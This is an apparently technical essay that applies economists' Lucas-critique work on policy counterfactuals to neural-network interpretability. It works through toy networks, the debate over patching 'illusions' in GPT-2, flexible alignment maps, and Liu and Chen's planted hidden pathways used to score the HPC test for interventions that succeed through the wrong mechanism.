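The policies in the first and third rows have the same total size. Under the small, persistent policy, people gradually come to believe that the regime has changed, and the effect of that belief on output cancels the policy's direct effect. Under the large policy, people come to believe this almost immediately but return to their old belief when the shocks stop. After four years, little remains of either the direct effect or the effect through beliefs. The model's predictions would be poor over the first few months, so the finding that a small, persistent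 intervention can be riskier than a large, brief one depends on the time horizon.

Shocks of ordinary size can add up to an unusually large total when a deliberate policy pushes them all in one direction, whereas random shocks partly cancel. If each shock had a permanent effect of the same size, 48 shocks of 0.67 standard deviations would add up to 32, while the sum of 48 random shocks would have a standard deviation of √48 ≈ 6.9. Dividing 32 by 6.9 gives a statistic of 4.6, close to the 4.53 that Leeper and Zha report for prices.

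The last row of the table is a false alarm, since the statistic is high even though the two regimes are similar and people's beliefs hardly change. Leeper and Zha therefore describe a high value as necessary but not sufficient for Lucas's argument to matter in practice. They add that a low value can mislead in special circumstances, when people do not firmly believe in the current regime. Using a model of American data from 1959 to 1998, they judged that many of the policies the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest.

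### Building a new rule out of old shocks

Some policy changes are too large for this approach. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, prove that in many standard models economists can evaluate these changes without the full theory of how people behave that they used to think was necessary. They only need to know how the economy responds to shocks to the existing rule, including shocks that the central bank announces in advance.

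In an invented example with a single period, the central bank sets the interest rate at i = 1.5π, where π is inflation. A rise in costs pushes inflation to 1, so the rate is 1.5. Past data show that an extra tightening of ν on top of the rule lowers inflation by 0.5ν, after everyone has reacted. The bank wants to know what would have happened under the stricter rule i = 2π. With the extra tightening, inflation is 1 − 0.5ν and the rate is 1.5(1 − 0.5ν) + ν. These satisfy the stricter rule when ν = 0.4, which gives inflation of 0.8 and a rate of 1.6. The calculation never uses the equations that describe households and firms.

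With many periods, the bank has to match the whole path of interest rates that people would expect under the new rule. An older method imposed the new rule through a surprise in each period. That method fails under Lucas's argument, because people who knew about the new rule would not be surprised every time. McKay and Wolf apply all the shocks at the start, as news about the future, so that people's expectations match the new rule too.

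Their proof assumes that the economy responds linearly, so that a shock twice as large has twice the effect. It also assumes that policy affects people only through the path they expect the policy variable to take. This second assumption fails when people use policy to infer something that only the government knows. McKay and Wolf give an earlier model of Lucas's, from 1972, as an example.

The method also needs a separate shock for each period, and economists have measured only a few kinds. McKay and Wolf used two measured shocks to approximate several alternative rules for monetary policy after a fall in investment. This worked well for every rule except a fixed interest rate. They consider the method less suitable for lasting changes, such as a new inflation target.

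### What stays fixed in a network

These economists were writing about economies, so applying their ideas to neural networks is an analogy, and the conclusions drawn from it below are not established results. Let h stand for all the activations at one layer, across every token position, and let w stand for the network's weights. The rest of the computation is

y = F(h, w)

Lucas objected to assuming that F and θ stay the same when policy changes. In one run of a network with frozen weights, F and w stay the same whatever an experimenter does to h. Later layers receive only h, so they compute the same output from a given h whether it came from a sentence or a patch. McKay and Wolf's second assumption, which is doubtful for many economies, therefore holds exactly in a network. Linearity, which they consider a reasonable approximation for ordinary ups and downs of the economy, generally fails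 in a network.

Since F itself can't change during the run, only a summary of F can be wrong. Interpretability findings are summaries of this sort, for example "this head carries the subject's number" or "these nineteen components do most of the work". There are four ways in which such a summary can fail under an intervention:

- Nonlinearity: the effect of an activation is different outside the range in which researchers measured it.
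- Broken correlations: two features always occur together on natural inputs, and the intervention changes only one of them.
- Reactions in later layers: components that do little on natural inputs respond to the altered activation and counteract or amplify it.
- Changed weights: further training replaces F with a different function.

Only reactions in later layers and changes to the weights resemble people adapting to a policy. The other two would occur in any fixed system studied over a limited range, including Haavelmo's car.

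### A toy network

A network with two internal features, a and b, is enough to show nonlinearity and broken correlations. Its output is

y = b + ReLU(a − 2)

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. On natural inputs a and b are always equal and lie between 0 and 1. The ReLU unit is therefore silent on every natural input, and y equals b. It also equals a, so a researcher who records a and y and fits a line will find a slope of exactly 1 with no error.

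The table compares that line with what the network does when an experimenter starts from a = b = 0 and sets new values.

| Intervention | Prediction from the line y = a | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| Set a and b to 1 (a natural state) | 1 | 1 |
| Patch a to 1, leave b at 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch b to 1, leave a at 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steer a to 5, leave b at 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Set a and b to 5 | 5 | 8 |

Patching a to 1 breaks the correlation. Both values are ordinary, but the combination never occurs naturally. The patch still correctly shows that a contributes nothing to the output on natural inputs. An experiment that kept a and b equal could not have shown this. Leaving the natural distribution is sometimes the only way to find out which of two correlated features the model uses.

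Steering a to 5 activates the ReLU unit and raises the output by 3. The network does not normally compute its output from a, although the observed correlation between a and y and the steering result both seem to be evidence that it does. In the last row, a and b stay equal, so no correlation is broken, and the whole error of 3 comes from nonlinearity.

Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, offers a compact way to describe the difference between a and b. Pearl argues that the original definition of super exogeneity is ambiguous because it refers to the parameters of probability distributions, and one can write the same distribution with different parameters. Describe two yes-or-no variables by their four joint probabilities, and every parameter in the distribution of y given x also appears in the distribution of x. Use the probability of x and the two conditional probabilities of y instead,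 and the overlap disappears. Pearl would replace the definition with

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x)

where do(x) means that an experimenter sets x, instead of merely observing it. The toy network's feature b passes this test. For a, natural inputs with a = 1 always give an output of 1. If an experimenter sets a to 1 on inputs drawn evenly from the natural range, the average output is 0.5, which is also the average when the experimenter sets a to 0.

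Pearl's equation is about particular values of x. The feature a has no effect at any value up to 2 but has an effect above 2, so the class of interventions still matters.

### How the economists' warnings apply to patching and steering

Small samples, the main explanation for why the economic tests missed failures, are much less of a problem in a neural network, because researchers can run thousands of prompts and a frozen model will usually give the same output each time it gets the same prompt. But tests can still miss failures for other reasons. If an intervention raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average effect is zero and a summary based on averages looks stable, much like Hendry and Santos's simulated economy. Researchers can avoid this mistake by reporting how the effect varies between prompts.

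Researchers could adapt the modesty statistic to check a steering result before trusting it. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the altered activation is where the experimenter changes it, while Leeper and Zha measure how unusual the consequences are. The two can differ. For example, an attention head might average a feature equally over 48 token positions, with values that vary independently and have a standard deviation of 1. The average then has a standard deviation of 1/√48, or about 0.14. Adding 0.67 at every position is a small change at each one but moves the average by 4.6 of its standard deviations. Adding 8 at a single position makes the activation there extremely unusual but moves the average by only 1.2 standard deviations. Neighbouring tokens in real text are related, so the average normally varies more and the 4.6 figure would be smaller.

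A low value wouldn't guarantee a correct explanation. In the toy network, natural values of a are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Patching a to 1 puts it 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which is below the warning level, but the line's prediction is still completely wrong. Leeper and Zha assume that the model already gets the direct effects right, and the line y = a does not. A high value doesn't imply a failure either. Patching a to 1.9 puts it almost five standard deviations above the mean, but the ReLU unit still outputs zero.

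### Where networks do adapt

A small change to the toy network gives a reaction in a later layer:

y = a + ReLU(b − a)

On natural inputs a and b are equal, the ReLU unit is inactive, and the output comes entirely from a. If a researcher sets a to 0 on an input where a = b = 1, the ReLU unit contributes 1 and the output does not change. The researcher might conclude that a was unimportant, when in fact the ReLU unit had acted as a backup. This response resembles a household changing its behaviour to offset a new policy, except that the network's weights stay the same.

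The people in Leeper and Zha's simulation also update their beliefs by a fixed rule, and the simulation computes their reactions from that rule. Leeper and Zha build on a remark by the economist Christopher Sims that Lucas's argument can be interpreted as pointing to an important source of nonlinearity. In that interpretation, a complete enough description of how people react would hold under both policies. Similarly, a description of a network can include a backup unit, but someone has to find the unit first, and data from natural inputs alone will not reveal it.

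Retraining is closer to what Lucas had in mind, because the function itself changes. Return to the first toy network and let training adjust two weights, u and c:

y = ub + c ReLU(a − 2)

The weights u and c both start at 1. Suppose a developer permanently adds 5 to a and then continues training, with the original outputs as the target. Since a now equals b + 5, the ReLU unit outputs b + 3, and the network produces (u + c)b + 3c when it should produce b. Only u = 1 and c = 0 give the right output for every input, so training to minimise the squared error removes the effect of steering. The developer had correctly measured an increase of 3 at b = 0 in the frozen network, but that was the effect of a surprise intervention, one the weights had not yet adjusted to.

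## Proofs and small constructed networks that show how patching can mislead

Grant and colleagues built networks small enough to check by hand. In these networks, an intervention produces exactly the predicted output, but it does so through a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use. Other researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and disagreed over whether it was a problem.

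### Why swapping coordinates leaves the natural region

Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Each of them is c + u for some vector u no longer than r. Take two on the edge:

source = c + (r, 0)

target = c + (0, r)

Patching the source's first coordinate into the target gives c + (r, r). This point lies √(r² + r²) = √2 r from the centre, about 41% further than any natural activation.

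Many swaps are less extreme. Patching the first coordinate of c + u into c + v gives a point outside the disc only if u₁² + v₂² > r². If natural activations cover the disc evenly and the researcher picks source and target at random, about 9% of swaps (½ − 4/π²) give a point outside the disc. Hundreds of such swaps will almost certainly produce at least one.

Grant and colleagues' general result about boxes relies on the fact that if no coordinate swap between activations in a set produces an activation outside it, the set must contain every combination of the values that its coordinates take individually. We can build any such combination (t₁, t₂, …, t_d), where each tᵢ is a value that coordinate i takes somewhere in the set, by changing one coordinate at a time. We start from an activation in the set whose first coordinate is t₁, patch in t₂ from an activation that has it, then t₃, and continue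 to the last coordinate. Every step stays inside the set, so the set contains (t₁, t₂, …, t_d).

Among convex shapes, which have no dents or gaps, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Some sets with gaps also meet it, such as the four corners of an axis-aligned rectangle. The theorem doesn't establish how often swaps leave the region, or whether the network responds differently when they do.

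### Changes that have no effect on the output

Some departures from natural activations don't change anything the network computes afterwards. The null-space of a weight matrix W is the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0, so adding one of these vectors to an activation h gives the same result, W(h + v) = Wh. Null-spaces can be large. For example, each MLP in the smallest GPT-2 model has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream only 768 numbers wide, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity never reach the rest of the model.

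Grant and colleagues extend this idea from a matrix to any later computation ψ. Their behavioural null-space, relative to a set X of activations, is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

Suppose two features a and b always rise together, and later layers respond only to the sign of b. Natural inputs might give (a, b) values of (1, 1) or (5, 5). Patching b from the first into the second gives (5, 1), which never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because b is still positive. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence from natural activations harmless, at least for the claim that later layers use the sign of b. They call a divergence pernicious if it undermines the claim the researcher is testing.

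A change that is harmless to one claim can be pernicious to another. If a layer computes h₁ − h₂ and a patch adds 3 to both, the layer's output does not change. But h₁ now contributes 3 more and h₂ contributes 3 less, so measurements of each neuron's contribution will be wrong for natural runs. Researchers may also change activations along a null-space direction on purpose, to test directly whether that direction has no effect.

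The behavioural null-space is hard to map in a real model. Grant and colleagues suggest an approximate check. They fit a flat surface to the natural activations nearest to the patched one, and take v to be the part of the patched activation that lies off this surface. Then they add v to many natural activations and see whether the output changes. The check covers only the activations and contexts that the researcher tries.

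### A flip through a silent unit

A hidden pathway is a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under an intervention. Grant and colleagues construct one with four inputs and three ReLU units. The score is s = the sum of the entries of ReLU(Wh + b), and a positive score means class A. The rows of W, with the matching entries of b, are:

- Unit 1: (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.5), with b₁ = −0.5
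- Unit 2: (0, 1, 0, 0), with b₂ = −0.5
- Unit 3: (1, 1, −1, −1), with b₃ = 0

Each class has two natural activations. The mean of class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the mean of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the vector from B to A is δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding a difference of means like this is a common way to steer a model.

| Activation | h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
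| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, plus δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, plus δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding δ makes the network classify both class-B activations as class A, as intended. In case 1, however, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural activation. The experiment therefore shows that δ can change the answer, but not how the network normally recognises class A.

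Case 2 goes through unit 1, which also responds to one of the natural class-A activations, but the match is imperfect. The first two inputs contribute 0.5 to unit 1, and the unit's bias cancels this exactly. The remaining 0.25 therefore comes from the fourth input, which is above zero in natural activations only for class B.

One of the two safeguards Grant and colleagues propose is to project the patched activation onto the convex hull of natural class-A activations, which here is the line segment between the two class-A points. The flip then disappears, and they conclude that it depended on leaving the natural region. But both patched activations project onto the midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which is class A's mean, and the network gives that point a score of 0. Projection therefore also cancels the flip in case 2, where no silent unit was involved. In this network, the average of two class-A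 activations is not in class A, so a flip's disappearance after projection doesn't show that the flip used a hidden pathway.

The other safeguard is to record which ReLU units are active. This works here because unit 3 is active in only one of the six rows. It would not detect a problem in a network without ReLU units, such as the toy example that began the GPT-2 dispute below.

### A change that appears only in some contexts

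A patch can also look safe in every context that a researcher tests and still cause trouble in another. Grant and colleagues extend the same network with a context value c and three possible answers. Writing u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the outputs of the three units, the scores are

A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + c − 1

The highest score wins, and a tie goes to the earlier letter. After the patch in case 1, u₃ is 0.5 and the other units are 0. A and B each score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5, so the answer is A unless c is above 0.75, when it is C. Without the patch, B scores 0.25 and C scores c − 1, so C wins only when c is above 1.25. Grant and colleagues correctly say that the context would not naturally produce C when c is below 1, but with their weights the threshold is 1.25.

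| Activation | Answer when c is small | C wins when c is above |
|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | A | 1.25 |
| A, case 2 | A | 1.5 |
| B, either case | B | 1.25 |
| B, case 1, plus δ | A | 0.75 |
| B, case 2, plus δ | A | 1.25 |

For c between 0.75 and 1.25, the patch that works through the silent unit makes the network output C, an answer that no natural activation produces. The other patch does not have this side effect. A researcher who tested both patches only at c = 0.5 would get the same answer from each and have no reason to prefer either.

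Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, which they define as a change that is in the null-space for some contexts but not for others. Their example stretches the definition a little, because the patch already changes the answer from B to A when c is small, and only the switch to C is dormant. They note that nobody can test every context, and recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and varying the context as far as possible. So a false explanation could matter even to someone who only wants to control the output.

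### A direction made of two unrelated parts

The hidden pathway in those examples needs a ReLU unit. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a related problem that can arise in a purely linear network. In one version of their toy example, the network turns a number x into three hidden values and then an output:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

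The output y always equals x, and the natural reading is that h₃ carries the signal. h₁ is "causally disconnected" because it varies with x but has no effect on y. h₂ is "dormant" because it could affect y but is always 0 on natural inputs.

Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected unit and the dormant one. Patching along a direction replaces the target's component along v with the source's. With target x = 1 and source x = 5, the results are:

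| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Natural, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch along v | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches give the output that the hypothesis predicts, but the patch along v does so without changing h₃. The two inputs differ in h₁, so their components along v differ, and moving the target along v also moves h₂ away from 0. Patching h₁ alone or h₂ alone would not change the output.

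Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2. Given a sentence like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should answer "Anna". Earlier research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 that use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups but did not seem to take part in the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction for the position signal, once among that MLP's neurons and once in the residual stream.

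| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing 100% would leave the model indifferent between the names. The direction in the MLP has a substantial effect, but most of it disappears without the null-space part, which by itself has no effect at all. The direction in the residual stream barely needs its null-space part. (No direction there is irrelevant to every later component, so for this row they used the directions that three of the name-copying heads do not read.)

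The MLP direction in GPT-2 also splits roughly equally between two parts, as the toy example suggests, with a null-space part of length 0.65 and a remainder of length 0.75. If a direction mixes a disconnected part and a dormant part at an angle α, the push along the dormant part is proportional to cos α sin α, which is largest when the two parts have equal weight.

In another test, they ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the change produced by the patch to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one. Because the weights were random, this direction could not have been something the layer had learned.

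Makelov and colleagues saw a stronger version of the pattern when they changed facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along DAS directions in its MLPs often changed the answer, but this effect disappeared when they removed the directions' null-space parts. They also show that each such patch corresponds to a small permanent edit of the MLP's weights. This may explain the earlier finding that editing a fact can work in layers that do not seem to store it.

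### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these results interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) and regard the results as discoveries about how networks represent information. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both papers.

Wu and colleagues first object that the test for an illusion also rejects correct explanations. The test removes a direction's null-space part and checks whether patching along the remainder still works. In the toy network, the direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), and removing its null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so h₃ would also count as an illusion under this test.

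The figure of 1.8 comes from a vector of length 0.45, but the patching formula requires length one. After rescaling, the same vector moves the output all the way to 5, so h₃ passes the test. The supposedly illusory direction v also passes. This network's single output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so removing the null-space part of any direction that affects the output leaves that same direction. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate h₃ from v in the toy network, though their calculation doesn't show it. GPT-2's MLP outputs 768 numbers instead of one, so the test is more informative there.

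Their second objection is that calling one direction real and the other illusory depends on the choice of coordinates. Define k₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and k₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2. The same network is then

y = √2k₁ + √2k₂ + h₃

which on natural inputs is x − x + x. In this description the network carries three copies of x, one with a minus sign. Patching k₁, which is the direction v, replaces the first copy, and patching h₃ replaces the last. Neither has a better claim to be the real one. Makelov and colleagues accept this about the toy network.

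Grant and colleagues' null-space leads to the same conclusion. The natural activation for x = 5 is (5, 0, 5). It differs from the result of patching h₃ by (4, 0, 0), and from the result of patching along v by (2, −2, 4). Both differences are in the null-space of the output weights, so the two patches are equally harmless for claims about the output alone. They lead to different conclusions only about how much each hidden unit contributes.

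The dispute about GPT-2 therefore depends on whether attention heads and MLPs are the right units for an explanation. Makelov and colleagues think they are, because many studies have found that heads and MLPs have different functions. Redescribing GPT-2 so that the MLP direction truly carries the signal would require mixing activations from separate components.

A further possibility is that the MLP carries two position signals that cancel. Patching the whole layer would change both and have no effect, while patching one direction would expose one of them. Grant and colleagues give a simple case:

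y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, where h₁ = h₂ on every natural input

The target (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Patching only h₂ from the source into the target gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, which matches the source's output, so h₂ appears to carry the signal. But on natural inputs the first two terms always cancel, and h₃ and h₄ determine the output. Grant and colleagues doubt that practical models contain such exact cancellation. In the longer first version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues agree that it is probably rare, but say they have no definition of the true explanation against which to judge an illusion.

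Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. To them, flipping 4.2% of answers looks like a failure to find anything, and a large relative change in the logit difference can be trivial in practice. If the probability of one name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. They add that in the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so it probably would not work for other pairs.

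The objection about facts is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiments with names, where the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. The low flip rate is also weaker evidence than it seems. When Wu and colleagues trained DAS on single attention heads in layer 8, every head scored 0%, including two that earlier work had linked to the position signal. Those two heads together scored below 20%. If several components share a signal, patching one may flip few answers even when it does contribute to them, so Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference.

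Both sides accept that patching the MLP direction shifts GPT-2's preference between the names, but they disagree about whether this reveals anything about the layer's normal role. The experiment with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues, because a patch that works just as well in an untrained layer is poor evidence of what the trained layer does.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

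The freedom to choose a direction was enough to cause this dispute, and DAS can be given far more freedom. In its usual form, it transforms activations with a matrix before swapping coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider what happens when any invertible function φ, which they call an alignment map, can replace the matrix. They prove that one can then match any algorithm to any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

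- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Suppose φ is a lookup table that assigns two codes to each natural activation, one for the variable in the hypothesis and one for everything else, and never uses a code twice. Swapping the first code between two inputs creates a pair that no natural activation has. Nothing determines which activation this new pair stands for, so φ can map it to any activation that gives the output the algorithm predicts. The hypothesis then passes every test, even if the swapped codes all come from real inputs, because the unnatural states used in the tests depend on how φ is defined.

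Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using the task with two names and Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Flexible maps reached 100% even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and their scores during training roughly followed the model's accuracy.

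That pattern suggests that restricting DAS to linear maps makes it more informative, but Sutter and colleagues could not justify the restriction formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests they too can learn part of the task. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in a random MLP was also linear.

Whether linear maps are sufficient depends on how models store information. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but they knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. A linear search could miss such a representation if one exists, and a search flexible enough to find it might also produce false positives.

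Testing on new data offers some protection. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's accuracy fell sharply. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

### Whether unnatural states are fair tests

One could argue that none of these examples is a problem, because a network defines an output for every activation, so even an experiment on unnatural activations reveals something true about the network. Wu and colleagues come close to this view when they say that well-supported cases of the effect would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

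Researchers who explain models by their input features have had a similar argument. Shapley values divide a prediction among the features by averaging how much it changes as each feature is revealed, over every possible order of revealing them. Values for the features not yet revealed can be drawn without regard to the revealed ones, but this can create impossible combinations. On-manifold attribution instead draws them only from cases that match the revealed features.

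Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum argued for the off-manifold option in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2020), because asking how a model depends on an input means asking what happens when someone sets it. Christopher Frye and colleagues argued for the on-manifold option in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), warning that impossible combinations of inputs can produce incorrect explanations and hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive attributes.

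A small example shows what each side gets right. Let x₁ and x₂ be two features that are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. Compare the models

f = x₁

g = x₁ + 10x₁(1 − x₂)

The extra term in g is zero whenever the features are equal, so both models give the same output on every real case. For the input (1, 1), the two methods divide the credit between x₁ and x₂ as follows.

| Model | Drawn without regard to known features | On-manifold |
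|---|---|---|
| f | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| g | 3 and −2.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Janzing and colleagues are right about claims concerning the function itself. The model f does not use x₂, and only the first method gives x₂ no credit. The on-manifold method gives f and g the same attributions. But suppose x₁ is an applicant's district and x₂ is ethnicity. A regulator checking whether scores differ between ethnic groups needs to know that they do, which the first method's zero for x₂ would hide. For g, the first method gives 3 and −2.5 because of a term that never affects a real applicant, so those figures explain real scores poorly.

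The same division applies to activations. Unnatural states are fair tests of claims about what the later layers would do with a given vector, such as whether a component is connected to the output, which of two correlated features has an effect, or whether a particular direction could steer the model. They are weaker evidence about which pathway produced the model's answer on an ordinary sentence, because a patch can succeed through units that were silent, or had no net effect, on that sentence. To support a claim about the pathway, a researcher also needs to show that it is active in natural runs and that its natural variation affects the answer.

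Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible search can always find unnatural states that agree with a hypothesis. Even for claims about the later layers, then, such states are a fair test only if the researcher first fixes the direction or map and then tries it on inputs not used to choose it.

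## Experiments with hidden pathways planted in language models

Researchers can check which units respond to natural activations in a network built by hand, but they have no such ground truth for a trained language model. When a patch flips a verb, they don't know in advance whether it worked through the mechanism the model normally uses, so they can't score a method meant to detect this. Grant and colleagues acknowledged that their own work lacked a principled way to classify harmful divergence. Liu and Chen got around the missing ground truth by adding hidden pathways to pretrained models and then checking which interventions depended on them.

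### Planting a pathway

A planted unit sits in a layer after the one where the experimenter intervenes. It reads the input x to that layer's MLP at the last token and computes

a(x) = ReLU(u·x − b)

where u is a direction of length one. The threshold b is the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, plus a margin of 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations. Suppose u·x has a standard deviation of 1 and never exceeds 2 on the prompts. With a margin of 0.5, the unit outputs zero until an intervention pushes u·x above 2.5. The model therefore behaves exactly as before on every benchmark prompt.

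Each modified model has 24 of these units. Half of them read directions in which natural activations vary a lot, so an intervention can trigger them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The rest read directions in which natural activations hardly vary. Going one standard deviation past the threshold moves the logit difference by about 3, nearly as much as pythia-1b's whole preference for the right verb in Yao and colleagues' experiment. The pathways come in four families:

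- **Silent:** new units write straight to the model's output scores.
- **Hijack:** the planted signal drives one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- **Distributed:** the signal is spread over 64 such neurons.
- **In-range:** the signal is spread over 128 neurons, with each one clipped to its natural range. Only the combination of values is unnatural.

The first three families are "visible", because individual neurons leave their natural range when the pathway is active.

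Liu and Chen compare the result of each intervention with the planted pathways on and off. They call an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the source prompt's answer only when the pathways are on. They use a looser label, "pathway-dominated", when the pathways supply more than half of the final logit difference. For example, if a positive logit difference favours the source's answer, an intervention that gives 3 with the pathways on and −1 with them off is a wrong-mechanism success. One that gives 3 and 1 is pathway-dominated, but it would have succeeded without them. Neither label covers hidden pathways that the model already had, so some successes counted as genuine could depend on those.

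The two tasks are verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she". The models are GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The experiments cover 928 configurations, which vary the model, task, place of intervention, pathway family and random seed. Across these there are 1,405,500 interventions, many at exaggerated strengths, including full patches, steering along a difference of means, and several versions of DAS.

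### Distance from natural activations

An obvious way to look for wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far the altered activation lies from the nearest natural one. Liu and Chen score this and other measures by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher on the measure than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. For example, if two wrong-mechanism successes have distances of 1 and 3, and two genuine ones have distances of 2 and 4, only one of the four pairs is in the right order (3 against 2), so the AUROC is 0.25.

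On the pronoun task, scores for nearest-neighbour distance ranged from 0.21 to 0.46 across all models and pathway families. Wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. On verb agreement, the scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.62.

Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change flip the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Suppose the model's own mechanism flips the pronoun once an activation has moved 4 units, but a planted pathway flips it after 2. Successes between 2 and 4 units depend on the pathway. Successes beyond 4 units count as genuine, even though the activation has moved further, because the pronoun would flip without the pathway. The poor scores therefore come partly from comparing interventions of very different strengths, and distance might do better among interventions of equal strength.

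Distance is more useful for finding interventions that trigger a pathway at all, whether or not they succeed. It scored 0.65 to 0.80 at this for visible pathways on the pronoun task. But harmless changes can also be large. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set a cut-off for nearest-neighbour distance that flagged 90% of the interventions that relied on a planted pathway. The same cut-off also flagged 95% of the changes that had no effect on later computation.

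### The Hidden-Pathway Contribution test

Liu and Chen propose testing whether the answer depends on unusual activity in later layers. Their Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) test works as follows:

1. Run the model on natural prompts. For each answer, record the range of every MLP neuron in the later layers at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Apply the intervention and note the answer and the logit difference, LD.
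3. Apply it again, but force every later neuron into the range recorded for that answer. Call the new logit difference LD_clamped.
4. Compute

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / M

where M is the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts. If an intervention gives a logit difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and M is 3, then HPC is 1. Neurons outside their natural range contributed as much as the model's typical preference for an answer. A change that later layers ignore leaves their neurons where they were, so clamping should make almost no difference to the output. The test doesn't require knowing where a pathway is, or whether there is one.

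The table gives the AUROC among successful interventions. Each range covers the four models and, in the "visible" columns, three pathway families.

| Measure | Visible, pronouns | Visible, verbs | In-range, pronouns | In-range, verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.44 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant and colleagues' null-space check | 0.57–0.86 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.46–0.59 |
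| Distance measured in later layers | 0.57–0.90 | 0.76–0.94 | 0.35–0.48 | 0.56–0.91 |
| HPC, clamping ranges | 0.82–0.94 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.63–0.94 |
| HPC, with local projection | 0.82–0.93 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.75–0.90 |

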